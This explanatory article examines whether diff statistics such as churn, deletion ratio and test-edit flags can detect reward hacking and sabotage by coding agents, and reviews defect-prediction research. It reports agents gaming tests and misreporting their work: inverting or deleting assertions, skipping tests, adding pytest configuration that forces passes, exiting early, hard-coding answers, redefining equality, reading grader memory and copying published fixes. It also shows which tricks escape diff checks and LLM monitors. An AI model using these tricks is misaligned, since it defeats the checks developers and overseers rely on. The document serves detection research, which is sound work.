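# Diff statistics as a signal of reward hacking and sabotage by coding agents

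## What do diff statistics measure, and what would they have to detect?

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing a software project's files and running commands. A developer gives it a bug report or feature request, and the agent repeatedly changes code and looks at the results until it stops and returns the edited project. The usual first check is the project's test suite, a collection of short programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

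Test suites also supply the reward when companies train agents. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) describes how it builds training tasks for Alibaba's Qwen models from the history of open-source projects. The team takes a merged change, separates the fix from its tests, and restores the project to its state before the fix. A script that runs the tests must fail on the broken code and pass once the fix is applied. The agent gets the broken version, and the script's pass or fail becomes its reward. The tests run only on the final files, so the reward does not depend on how the agent produced them.

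People usually see an agent's work as a diff (or patch), a list of the lines added and removed between two versions of the code. On the code-hosting site GitHub, the diff is part of a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a page with the results of automated checks, such as tests, and a "Files changed" view where reviewers comment on the diff line by line.

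Careful review is slow, so an easily computed number that helped reviewers decide where to look would be useful. Diff statistics are easy to compute because they don't require judging what the code means. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) computed several of them for 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. They suggest that agents' pull requests that delete a lot or touch many files may deserve a closer look. They also concede that such metrics "do not capture intent or correctness", and that linking these patterns to concrete risks still needs work.

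### A small diff and its numbers

Suppose a function that should return the median of a list gives wrong answers for lists of even length, and two assertions (lines in a test that state what must be true) fail. An agent asked to make the tests pass returns the diff below. A minus sign marks a deleted line, a plus sign marks an added one, and the other lines of code are unchanged.

```diff
--- a/stats.py
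+++ b/stats.py
 def median(values):
-    values.sort()
-    return values[len(values) // 2]
+    ordered = sorted(values)
+    middle = len(ordered) // 2
+    return ordered[middle]
--- a/tests/test_stats.py
+++ b/tests/test_stats.py
 def test_median():
     assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
-    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
-    assert median([7, 5]) == 6
+    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) in (2.5, 3)
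```

Say the two files together hold 80 lines, before and after.

| Statistic | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | 3 in the source file + 1 in the test file | 4 |
| Lines deleted | 2 + 2 | 4 |
| Churn | added + deleted | 8 |
| Relative churn | churn ÷ size of the files changed, 8 ÷ 80 | 0.10 |
| Deletion ratio | deleted ÷ churn, 4 ÷ 8 | 0.50 |
| Files touched | source file and test file | 2 |
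| Share of changed lines in tests | 3 ÷ 8 | 37.5% |
| Test-edit flag | does the change modify or delete an existing test file, or the code that runs the tests? | yes |

Researchers do not all count alike. Nagappan and Ball (2005), in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, compared two releases of Windows Server 2003. For them "churned" code meant added and changed lines only; their "lines worked on", which includes deletions, comes closest to the churn in the table. Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, looked at single changes instead of whole releases, and divided lines added and lines deleted separately by file size. (Their models also used the entropy of a change, meaning how evenly it spreads over files, and the developer's experience, which comes from the project's history.)

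Diff statistics also depend on the software that produces them and on its settings. Git, the standard version-control tool, counts only added and deleted lines, so changing one character in a line counts as one addition and one deletion. Git can detect a renamed file if the old and new versions are similar enough, with a default threshold of 50%. With rename detection off, it counts the whole old file as deleted and the whole new file as added. Re-indenting a block inflates churn unless the user tells Git to ignore whitespace. The counts can also depend on which line-matching algorithm Git uses, and binary files get no line count. A threshold such as "deletion ratio above 0.6" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the settings.

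### Counting lines, parsing code and reading it

Everything in the table needs only the text of the diff and a rule for recognising test files by name. Syntax-tree features also need a parser, which turns source code into a tree of its grammatical parts (functions, conditions, assertions), and a program that counts the parts a change removed or altered. In the median example, line counts show three changed lines in a test file, while the syntax tree shows that three assertions became two and that a membership check replaced an exact comparison.

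*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of detecting cheating by coding agents, used 15 features of this sort. Seven record how the agent edited the tests, such as changing only the formatting, weakening cases, or editing cases without weakening them. Most of the others count the test cases the agent removed, changed or added, and its edits to the code that runs them. A larger set of 22 features adds signs that the files contain the visible tests' inputs and outputs verbatim. These features are much more detailed than line counts, but computing them still doesn't require a language model.

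Neither method can show whether `in (2.5, 3)` is a sensible allowance or a way to let a wrong answer through. A reader has to know what a median is to judge that. The reader may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to read the code or the record of the agent's run and decide whether the agent cheated. Another option is to run held-out tests, which the agent could not see while it worked. These distinctions matter when interpreting the evidence, because a good result for "static features" may come entirely from the parsed test cases, in which case it is no evidence that churn is informative.

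### Accidents, cheating and sabotage

A flag on a diff could be meant to find any of three things, each of which requires different evidence. One is an accidental bug, where the author tried to do the task but got something wrong.

Reward hacking means raising the measured score, usually by passing tests, without doing the task the score was meant to measure. In the median diff, for example, the new source code looks tidier but still returns 3 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2, whose median is 2.5. The agent loosened one assertion to accept the wrong answer and deleted the other (test tampering). An agent could instead leave the tests alone and add a special case that recognises the list and returns 2.5 (hard-coding), or copy an existing solution from the web or the repository's history (answer retrieval).

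Weak tests also let plain bugs through, so a wrong patch that passes is not proof of cheating. The Qwen Team distinguish ordinary false passes, which result from gaps in the tests, from reward hacking, in which the agent actively exploits a leak or a weakness. Jiang and colleagues also distinguish attempts from successes. They told a small model to make the tests pass by any means necessary, and let it edit the tests. Of 15,200 runs in their test set, 2,478 contained a shortcut, but only 333 of those passed the visible tests while failing hidden ones. The diffs a study has to detect therefore depend heavily on whether it counts attempts or successes.

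Sabotage is a deliberately harmful change made to look like legitimate work. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 uses the word for an AI model exploiting or tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions in ways that raise the risk of a later catastrophe. The threats it considers include inserting security vulnerabilities into important code. Anthropic's definition also covers harm that a model does inadvertently, which a reviewer would find hard to distinguish from deliberate harm in a single diff.

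The median function shows how little the numbers help with this. Here are the added lines of an honest repair that deletes the same four lines as before:

```diff
+    ordered = sorted(values)
+    low, high = (len(ordered) - 1) // 2, len(ordered) // 2
+    return (ordered[low] + ordered[high]) / 2

+    assert [median([4, 1, 3, 2]), median([7, 5])] == [2.5, 6]
```

This version correctly averages the two middle values and combines two assertions into one without weakening either. Every number in the table stays the same. The count of assertions also falls from three to two, as it did when the agent cheated, so a syntax-tree feature would have to record the kind of comparison to distinguish the two versions.

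The first added line could instead be `ordered = sorted(set(values))`, which discards duplicates. All the tests would still pass, because none of their lists contains a repeated number, but the median of 1, 1, 4 would come out as 2.5 instead of 1. A careless author could write that line by accident, and so could a saboteur who wanted the project's figures to be wrong without anyone noticing, but on purpose. The diff statistics would again be unchanged. A careful reader would find the fault but couldn't tell from the code whether it was deliberate. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the agent's reasoning or a pattern over many changes.

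Folding two assertions into one is a small example of refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. Agents refactor often. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) examined 14,998 commits (saved sets of changes) by agents, and in 26.1 percent of them the agent refactored code and said so in the commit message. Refactoring can move, delete and rewrite many lines without changing the code's behavior.

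### How to score a flag

Take 100 invented changes. In 10 of them the agent cheated, and the other 90 are honest. The test-edit flag gives these results:

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged changes that involve cheating, here 8 of 26, or 31 percent. Recall is the share of cheating changes that the rule flags, 8 of 10, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of honest changes that the rule flags, 18 of 90, or 20 percent. Accuracy is the share of all 100 changes that the rule classifies correctly, which is also 80 percent. Accuracy is a poor guide when cheating is rare, because a rule that never flagged anything would score 90 percent here.

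Churn and most other diff statistics take a range of values, so using them to flag diffs requires a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 500 lines to 200 never reduces recall, but it usually adds false alarms. The AUC ("area under the curve") measures a detector's performance without requiring a cut-off. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case higher than a random good one, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

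The table contains 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one cheating change and one honest change. In 8 × 72 = 576 pairs, only the cheating change is flagged, which counts as a win. In 8 × 18 + 2 × 72 = 288 pairs, both changes are flagged or neither is, which counts as half a win. The AUC is therefore (576 + 144) ÷ 900 = 0.80. Jiang and colleagues compute their AUC this way, but compare only runs on the same programming problem and then average over problems. Otherwise a detector could score well just by recognising the problems on which cheating is more common.

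Although this flag has an AUC of 0.80, a reviewer using it would open 26 diffs to find 8 cheats. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warn that the ROC plot, whose area the AUC measures, can mislead when bad cases are rare. If cheating were rarer, the flag's precision would fall but its AUC would stay the same.

### Two conditions for a useful flag

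A flag can work only if the bad behaviour leaves the trace that the flag measures, and reward hacking does not always do so. The Qwen Team ran an automated review of their agent's training runs for possible cheating. The review found tampering with the tests' expected results in 3.7 percent of runs and with the machinery that runs the tests in 8.3 percent. It found overfitting to visible tests, which means writing code to fit the particular cases the agent could see, in 30 percent, and an agent can do that without editing a test file. Answer retrieval may be even harder to spot. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on training its own model, describes agents that downloaded a published fix and built their patch from it. The resulting diff can look like a competent repair because a competent developer wrote the original fix.

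Honest work must also rarely leave the same trace, but editing tests is a routine part of programming. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that about 60 percent of 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects changed test code, whether or not an agent took part. That figure includes newly added tests, so a flag restricted to changes in existing tests would go off less often. Diff size has no fixed normal range either. Ogenrwot and Businge found that people's pull requests touch more files than agents' do, whereas *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that Claude's and Devin's touch more files than people's, and Copilot's and Cursor's touch fewer. A cut-off tuned to Copilot's ordinary work could flag much of Claude's.

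## What traces do coding agents' exploits leave in a diff?

Documented exploits range from an inverted assertion in a test file, which any reviewer can see, to a copied solution that leaves no trace in the diff. Many of the recorded cases come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. As in the Qwen Team's training tasks, a grading program runs the developers' tests on the agent's version of the code. SWE-bench Verified is a subset that people have checked, SWE-bench Multilingual covers nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks.

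### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

On an ordinary benchmark, someone has to read each passing run to tell whether the agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making the tests contradict the task. A language model altered the tests in two ways. A "one-off" task has one wrong expected value. For example, if the description implies that `f(2)` is 4, the test checks for 5. A "conflicting" task keeps the correct assertion and adds the wrong one, so no consistent function can pass both.

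For its SWE-bench tasks, the benchmark excludes any altered test that the developers' own fix or an empty patch could pass, which leaves 349 tasks in each version. It also includes 103 tasks in each version from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems, but these did not go through that check. Agents were instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passes has therefore violated the specification somehow, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

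*ImpossibleBench* reports high cheating rates for models from 2025. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, the rates were 76 percent for GPT-5, 70 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54 for Claude Opus 4.1, 48 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39 for o3. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they were 54 percent for GPT-5, 50 for Opus 4.1 and 49 for o3. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, stricter instructions cut its rate from 92 percent to 1 percent.

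These figures measure how often an agent puts passing the tests above its instructions when it can't do both, not how often it cheats on normal work. A human developer who found a plainly wrong assertion might well correct it too. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, gives far lower figures from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for the ordinary SWE-bench Verified tasks. At least 0.1 percent of runs succeeded by looking up newer code, and at least 0.2 percent by disabling assertions.

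Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 sort the models' successful cheats into four methods: editing tests, overloading comparison operators, keeping hidden state between calls, and special-casing particular tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of their cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14 percent of the time, so test edits made up less than 58 percent of their cheats. A test-edit flag would catch about four in five of Claude's cheats and a considerably smaller share of GPT-5's, although the two cheated about equally often.

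Restricting access to the tests changes this mix. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and greatly reduced cheating by Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests. It did not stop special-casing or operator overloading. Read-only tests are still a sensible precaution, but they prevent the cheats that a test-edit flag could catch, and the remaining cheats are harder to see.

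### Edits to tests and expected values

In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was working on scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, where a test required two objects to be different. The agent changed `is not` to `is`, so the test required them to be the same, and added a three-line comment justifying the change. Git would count four lines added and one deleted, for a churn of 5 and a deletion ratio of 0.2. The edit would also set the test-edit flag. Counting assertions wouldn't reveal the reversal, because the test still has one.

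Deleting tests produces different numbers. Zhong and colleagues mention a developer who complained that an assistant had "just casually deleted my test file". If such a file had 200 lines, deleting it would add 200 to churn, and the deletion ratio would approach 1 unless the agent also wrote a lot of new code. Test tampering can therefore produce high or low values of churn and deletion ratio. Only the test-edit flag and the share of changed lines that are in tests move in the same direction in both cases.

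Editing a test doesn't always raise an agent's score. In 2025, CAISI searched its old SWE-bench Verified logs and found agents changing expected outputs and suppressing warnings and exceptions. None of these attempts raised a score, because the grading program restores the original test files before it runs them. A flag on the diff would still have caught the attempts.

### Skipped tests, test configuration and early exits

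An agent can also leave every assertion unchanged but keep it from running. In CAISI's logs, some agents marked failing tests to be skipped. A skip marker usually adds one line above the test, so churn rises by 1, the deletion ratio falls slightly or stays the same, and the assertion count doesn't change. The test-edit flag is still set, because the marker is in a test file.

Configuration files are harder to cover. Python's usual test runner, pytest, automatically loads a file with a particular name if it finds one in the project, and code in that file can change how pytest reports results. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses an exploit in which the submission includes such a file to make pytest report every test as passed. The diff has one new file with a few added lines and no deletions. A flag that only covers existing test files would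 miss it. To catch such files, the flag needs a list of file names that have a special meaning for the test runner or for Python itself. For example, CAISI saw o3 try, unsuccessfully, to add a start-up file that Python runs before any other code, so that the tests would import a newer copy of the library o3 was meant to repair.

The same 2026 paper includes an early-exit exploit. When a program ends, it returns a number to the operating system, and zero means success. If the submitted function ends the whole process with a zero before any assertion runs, a grader that checks only that number records a pass. The exploit adds only one or two lines to a source file, so it doesn't trigger the test-edit flag and barely changes churn. However, a parser could easily find the exit call, which rarely belongs in an ordinary library function.

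### Hard-coding with the tests untouched

When an agent hard-codes expected results, the cheat appears in the source files, where the agent is supposed to be working. *ImpossibleBench* includes a case from Django, a Python framework for websites, in which the tests expected two different results from the same database settings. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that checked for the exact settings in the test, counted the calls, and returned a different database name on the second one. The code's comments named the test. The diff consists mostly of added lines in one source file, so the deletion ratio drops, as it does when an agent adds a legitimate feature.

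Diff size is no guide either. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2,900-line hash table that memorises test cases. By contrast, CAISI found that o4-mini, when asked to fix a bug in which an assertion inside the library failed, commented the assertion out. Git counts this as one line deleted and one added, a churn of 2. The edit does not trigger the test-edit flag because the assertion was in the library's code, not in a test, but a syntax-tree feature that counts assertions in source files would fall by one.

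Features that search the source for the tests' own inputs and outputs, like those in *HACKTRACE*, would probably catch the Django case. But another agent's work on the same task gave them very little to match. The task was to replace two outdated setting names with new ones, and the altered test expected the outdated value to take priority when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that accepts both names and prefers the old one, and explained this as backward compatibility. The code gets the priority wrong but contains no special case or copied test value. Claude Opus 4, which Zhong and colleagues used as a monitor, read the whole record of the run and accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. In their tests on SWE-bench, such monitors detected between 42 and 65 percent of cheats.

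### Changes made while the program runs

Some exploits alter the grading program in memory after it has started, so the test files on disk never change. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, collects several by OpenAI's o3. In one of METR's tasks, o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. The grader computed the correct answer, ran o3's kernel, compared the results and measured the time. The code o3 submitted searched the running grader's memory for the correct answer and returned it.

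The submission also tampered with the timing. A graphics processor works in the background while the main program continues, so a fair timer has to wait for it to finish before reading the clock. The submission disabled that wait, so the kernel appeared to take almost no time. Zhong and colleagues cite another METR case in which o3 replaced the timing function. In a different task, o3 replaced the evaluator with a stand-in that always reported success, and in another it returned an object that counts as equal to anything. GPT-5 used the same equality trick in *ImpossibleBench*, adding about a dozen lines that made an error code equal to any string.

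All these changes appear in the diff as added lines in source files. When the task is to write a new program, an honest solution also consists almost entirely of added lines, so the deletion ratio is near zero either way. The test-edit flag isn't set because the agent never touches a test file. A parser could look for code that assigns a new value to a function from another module, or redefines equality, but legitimate programs do both too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, a report on a testbed with 26 kinds of exploit, describes an even less conspicuous one, in which the submitted code changes its inputs to cases with known answers and the grader then computes its expected outputs from the changed inputs. Ordinary code often changes its inputs too, as the original median function did when it sorted its list in place.

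A comment in o3's kernel called the relevant line a shortcut, so anyone who read the code would have caught the cheat. METR found its cases by looking for suspiciously high scores on some tasks and by having a model read the outputs on others. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people reviewed the flagged runs. By this count, o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, one of METR's task collections, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the entire scoring function there. It also warns that it may have missed cases. In a sample of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two methods found five cheats, of which both caught two, the model reader alone caught two, and the score check alone caught one.

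### Copied fixes

The bugs in SWE-bench already have published fixes, so an agent that finds one can pass without changing the tests or fooling the grader. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 audit by Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. An auditing agent read the task and the full record of each run, without being told whether the run had passed, and judged whether the model had retrieved the known answer. The model had done so in 63 percent of the successful runs. In 57 percent of all runs, it found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9 percent, it searched the project's history, which still contained the later commit with the fix.

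Cursor then ran the benchmark again with the history removed and web access restricted. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. If 63 percent of Opus 4.8's original passes came from retrieved fixes, as the audit suggested, that is about 55 of every 100 tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points. So the model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

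*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behavior in three openly available models. With ordinary instructions and network access on SWE-bench Multilingual, the models tried to obtain or recall an existing solution in 61 to 90 percent of runs. Cutting off the network barely changed how often they tried, but for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next it reduced successful attempts from 79 to 34 percent of runs. Adding an instruction to work out the solution independently reduced attempts to between 9 and 14 percent. These results call for some caution because the three tested models also served as the judges, deciding by majority vote. In a check on the Qwen model's runs, people agreed with the judges about 88 percent of the time on whether an attempt had occurred.

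Public benchmarks might be a special case, since a model may recognise them. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, therefore used 20 tasks from a private collection, based on three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The sandbox had no network access and no later commits, and the agents could read and plan but not edit. Gui ran eight models three times on each task and sorted their searches by how far they went beyond normal engineering. In the mildest searches, agents looked for later commits with ordinary version-control commands. In more serious ones, they searched Git's raw storage for deleted commits, and in the worst, they searched the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests.

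Nearly every model tried something of the kind. The only two tasks that prompted no attempt were among the easiest, and one was to correct an email address in a copyright header. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that FFmpeg's developers had fixed the bug and tried to download their code. The network was closed, so it worked out a fix by analysis. If it had been able to submit a patch, the diff would have contained honest work and no trace of the attempted download. The runs produced no diffs, so Gui's evidence consists entirely of commands and recorded reasoning.

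Gui ran Claude Opus 4.8 as a separate baseline and found no exploits, apart from one search that Gui considers normal for the task. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, which is hard to reconcile with Cursor's audit of the same model. The two studies used different tasks, tools and instructions, and Jain notes that telling a model to keep working without stopping increased its attempts. Neither study tested which difference matters, so Gui's result is better read as a finding about one setting than about recent Claude models in general.

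### Why a copied fix has the statistics of a correct one

Suppose the developers fixed a bug by adding four lines and deleting two in one source file. One agent works out the same change from the code, and another downloads the developers' fix. Both diffs have a churn of 6, a deletion ratio of 0.33 and no test edits. Any other measure based only on the diff, including syntax-tree features and an LLM judge's score, will also match because the text is identical. A detector comparing copied patches with identical honest ones will therefore tie every time, giving an AUC of 0.5. Held-out tests don't help either, because the copied fix is correct.

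The second agent may have copied the code without retyping it. In one of Cursor's examples, Composer 2.5 found the developers' commit in the project's history and applied it with a single Git command. If the developers had edited tests in that commit, the agent's diff would trigger the test-edit flag, but so would the developers' own diff.

Copied and honest patches will sometimes differ, because agents often solve a bug in their own way. A detector might learn that copied patches look more like the work of the project's developers, but it would then be flagging patches for resembling competent human work. On a benchmark, a long, nearly word-for-word match between the agent's patch and the reference patch (the developers' actual fix) would be suspicious. However, this check requires more than the diff, short fixes can match by coincidence, and a bug that nobody has fixed yet has no reference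 patch.

An agent that saw the project's code in training can reproduce the fix from memory without looking anything up. Ludwig and colleagues count this as an exploit, whereas Gui counts it as honest because the knowledge was already in the model when the run began. The diff is the same under either definition. Detecting retrieval requires the record of the run, including its searches, downloads and Git commands.

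In at least one training set-up, runs with the exploits that were easiest to see in the diff passed least often. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the Qwen Team's model passed 60.0 percent of its training runs overall, 47.3 percent of those in which it tampered with expected results, 41.5 percent of those in which it tampered with the testing machinery, and 72.3 percent of those in which it retrieved a solution. These are correlations, and the model may have tampered mostly when a task was going badly. The team had also closed several known loopholes beforehand. Still, if the pattern is causal, training on test results alone would favour retrieving a solution, which leaves no trace in the diff, over tampering, which a diff can reveal.

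| Exploit | Where it appears | Line counts | Test-edit flag | Other visible feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an expected value or comparison | Test file | Churn slightly up; deletion ratio can go either way | Up | Altered value or operator in the parsed test |
| Deleting tests | Test file | Churn and deletion ratio up | Up | Fewer assertions |
| Skipping tests | Test file | About one line added | Up | Skip marker |
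| Adding a configuration or start-up file | New file | A few lines added, none deleted | Up only if the rule covers new files of this kind | Special file name |
| Exiting early | Source file | One or two lines added | Down | Exit call in library code |
| Hard-coding | Source file | From a few lines to thousands, mostly added | Down | Test inputs or outputs in the source, if copied literally |
| Disabling a check in the source | Source file | One line added, one deleted | Down | Fewer assertions in source files |
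| Altering the grader while it runs | Source file | Mostly added lines | Down | Replaced functions or redefined equality, which honest code may also contain |
| Retrieving the answer | Wherever the real fix belongs | Same as the real fix | Same as the real fix | None in the diff |

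## How well do change statistics predict ordinary bugs?

Software engineers were using counts such as churn to look for accidental bugs long before coding agents existed. Some of their models estimate the risk of bugs in whole files. Just-in-time defect prediction estimates the risk of each change when its author submits it, while the author still remembers the reasons for it and can easily correct it. Researchers have tested this on hundreds of thousands of changes, so the results give a good idea of how well a diff's statistics predict honest mistakes. Whether the same statistics can help detect cheating depends on why the predictions work.

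### How a change gets its label

Training a prediction model requires knowing which past changes introduced bugs. Most researchers identify them with SZZ, an algorithm that Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. As Kamei and colleagues describe it, SZZ first searches commit messages for words such as "fixed" or "bug" and for bug report numbers. It looks up those numbers in the project's bug tracker to confirm that the change fixed a bug. For each line that the fix altered, it then finds the earlier change that last touched that line. It labels those earlier changes "bug-introducing" and all others clean.

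Suppose a developer adds the faulty line `ordered = sorted(set(values))` to the median function. Seven months later a user reports a wrong median, and a second developer replaces the line in a change with the message "Fixed bug 812". SZZ links the message to report 812 in the tracker, traces the replaced line to the change that added it, and labels that change as bug-introducing, whether the first developer made a mistake or sabotaged the code.

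SZZ can mislabel changes in several ways. If the second developer had written only "correct the median", SZZ would have missed the fix and counted the faulty change as clean. If someone had re-indented the line in the meantime, a simple version of SZZ would have identified the re-indenting as the source of the bug. A fix that only adds a missing check replaces no old line, so SZZ has no line to trace. If a fix also tidies unrelated lines, SZZ marks the changes that wrote those lines as faulty too.

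The share of changes labeled bug-introducing depends heavily on how strictly researchers match fixes to bug reports. For the Mozilla project, Kamei and colleagues required every fix to correspond to a report in the tracker and labeled 5 percent of changes as bug-introducing. An earlier study by Kim, Whitehead and Zhang, which used a smaller sample and accepted fixes without that check, got 29.9 percent. *The Need for a Fine-grained approach in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Ng and Cheng, 2021) points out that the label also covers the whole change, even if only one of its files contains the bug.

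Researchers disagree about how much these errors matter. *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites one study of 38 Apache projects in which many of the fixes SZZ identified were wrong or imprecise, and another in which the choice of SZZ version made little difference to the prediction models' accuracy.

Labels also take a long time to arrive. In the six projects that Zeng and colleagues studied, the median delay between a bug and its fix ranged from 243 days for the programming language Go to 526 days for Qt, a toolkit for building graphical programs. They left out the most recent changes because many of the bugs in them would not have been found yet.

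### Fourteen measurements of a change

Kamei and colleagues computed 14 metrics for each change, in five groups. Many later studies reuse the same list.

| Group | Metrics | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Subsystems (top-level directories), directories and files modified; entropy | The diff |
| Size | Lines added; lines deleted; length of the files before the change | The diff, and the old files for their length |
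| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a bug | The author's message |
| History | Number of developers who changed these files before; average time since the files last changed; number of distinct changes that last touched them | The project's history |
| Experience | Author's earlier changes; the same with recent years counting more; author's earlier changes to the same subsystems | The project's history |

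Only six of the 14 metrics come from the diff alone: the four diffusion metrics, lines added and lines deleted. The others describe the code's past or the person who changed it. A developer's recent experience score, for example, is 3/1 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 6 if they made three changes this year, four last year and three the year before.

Entropy measures how evenly a change spreads over its files. If p is the share of the changed lines that falls in a given file, then H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the files. Take a change of 60 lines in three files:

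| Changed lines per file | Calculation | H | H ÷ log₂ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 3 × (1/3 × 1.585) | 1.585 | 1.00 |
| 30, 20, 10 | 1/2 × 1 + 1/3 × 1.585 + 1/6 × 2.585 | 1.459 | 0.92 |
| 58, 1, 1 | 0.967 × 0.049 + 2 × (0.0167 × 5.907) | 0.244 | 0.15 |

Entropy (H) is highest when the changed lines are spread evenly across files, and it is 0 when a change touches only one file. The maximum rises with the number of files, n, so Kamei and colleagues divide H by log₂ n to compare changes that touch different numbers of files. The idea is that a scattered change is harder to get right because its author has to keep track of more places. In the median example, the cheating diff and the honest one both change five lines in the source file and three in the test file, so both have an entropy of 0.95.

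### What the early models could predict

Mockus and Weiss (2000) studied the software of a large telephone switch, the 5ESS. They estimated the risk of each modification request, which could involve many separate changes, from measurements such as the subsystems and files it touched and the lines it added. According to Kamei and colleagues, Mockus and Weiss found that the number of subsystems was related to the probability of a defect, and that changes by more experienced programmers were significantly less likely to cause one.

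Nagappan and Ball found that relative churn predicted the defect density of parts of Windows Server 2003 better than absolute churn did. A change of 200 lines may be a rewrite of a small file or a minor edit to a huge one. Kamei and colleagues had another reason to use relative counts: the raw numbers of lines added and deleted were so closely correlated that a model could not separate their effects.

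Kamei and colleagues studied a much broader set of more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. They fitted a logistic regression to each project. The model multiplies each measurement of a change by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the change is buggy. Fitting finds the weights that best match the known outcomes. Because buggy changes were rare, they first discarded clean ones at random until the training data held equal numbers of both. They counted a change as risky if its probability exceeded 0.5.

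Each model was trained on nine tenths of a project's changes and tested on the remaining tenth, and this was repeated until every tenth had served as the test. This procedure, called ten-fold cross-validation, somewhat favors the models, because a model may train on changes made after the ones it is tested on. On average, the models found 64 percent of the changes that introduced bugs, and 34 percent of the changes they flagged had introduced bugs.

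Kamei and colleagues translate this into a daily workload for the open-source projects. An average project received 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 introduced bugs. The model would flag 3.4 changes, including 1.3 buggy ones, so developers would also check 2.1 sound changes a day. That seems tolerable when one change in five is buggy, but precision was very low in the commercial project where only 2.5 percent of changes introduced bugs.

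Kamei and colleagues also tested how useful the predictions are when reviewing time is limited. They assumed that the effort of reviewing a change is proportional to the lines it adds and deletes, and asked what share of the buggy changes a team could find with 20 percent of the effort needed to review every change. Picking changes at random would find 20 percent of them. Starting with the changes that the model rated most likely to be buggy found only 5 percent in the open-source projects and 8 percent in the commercial ones. Large changes are more likely to contain a bug, but they take so long to review that the team would get through few of them. A second model, which predicted risk per changed line, found 28 and 43 percent.

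The buggy changes that the first model missed tended to touch few files and not to be bug fixes themselves. Several metrics also had inconsistent effects. For example, changes to recently edited files were riskier in the open-source projects but safer in two of the commercial ones. Kamei and colleagues suggest that this may reflect differences in when each project's developers find and record bugs, in which case the metrics partly predict the developers' habits.

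### Counting added lines against neural networks

Later researchers hoped that neural networks would do better by reading the changed code. Zeng and colleagues tested two such networks, DeepJIT and CC2Vec, on 310,370 changes from six open-source projects. SZZ labelled 81,300 of these changes as buggy. For the main comparison, they took three years of changes from each project, trained on the earlier 80 percent and tested on the later 20 percent. This is closer to real use than mixing old and new changes.

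Lines added did best when each of the 14 metrics was tried separately. A logistic regression on lines added alone had an average AUC of 0.725, compared with 0.707 for DeepJIT, 0.706 for CC2Vec and 0.673 for a regression on all 14 metrics. The neural networks did better on two of the six projects, Eclipse Platform and Go. The simple model's predicted risk always rises with lines added, so it ranks changes exactly as sorting them by lines added would.

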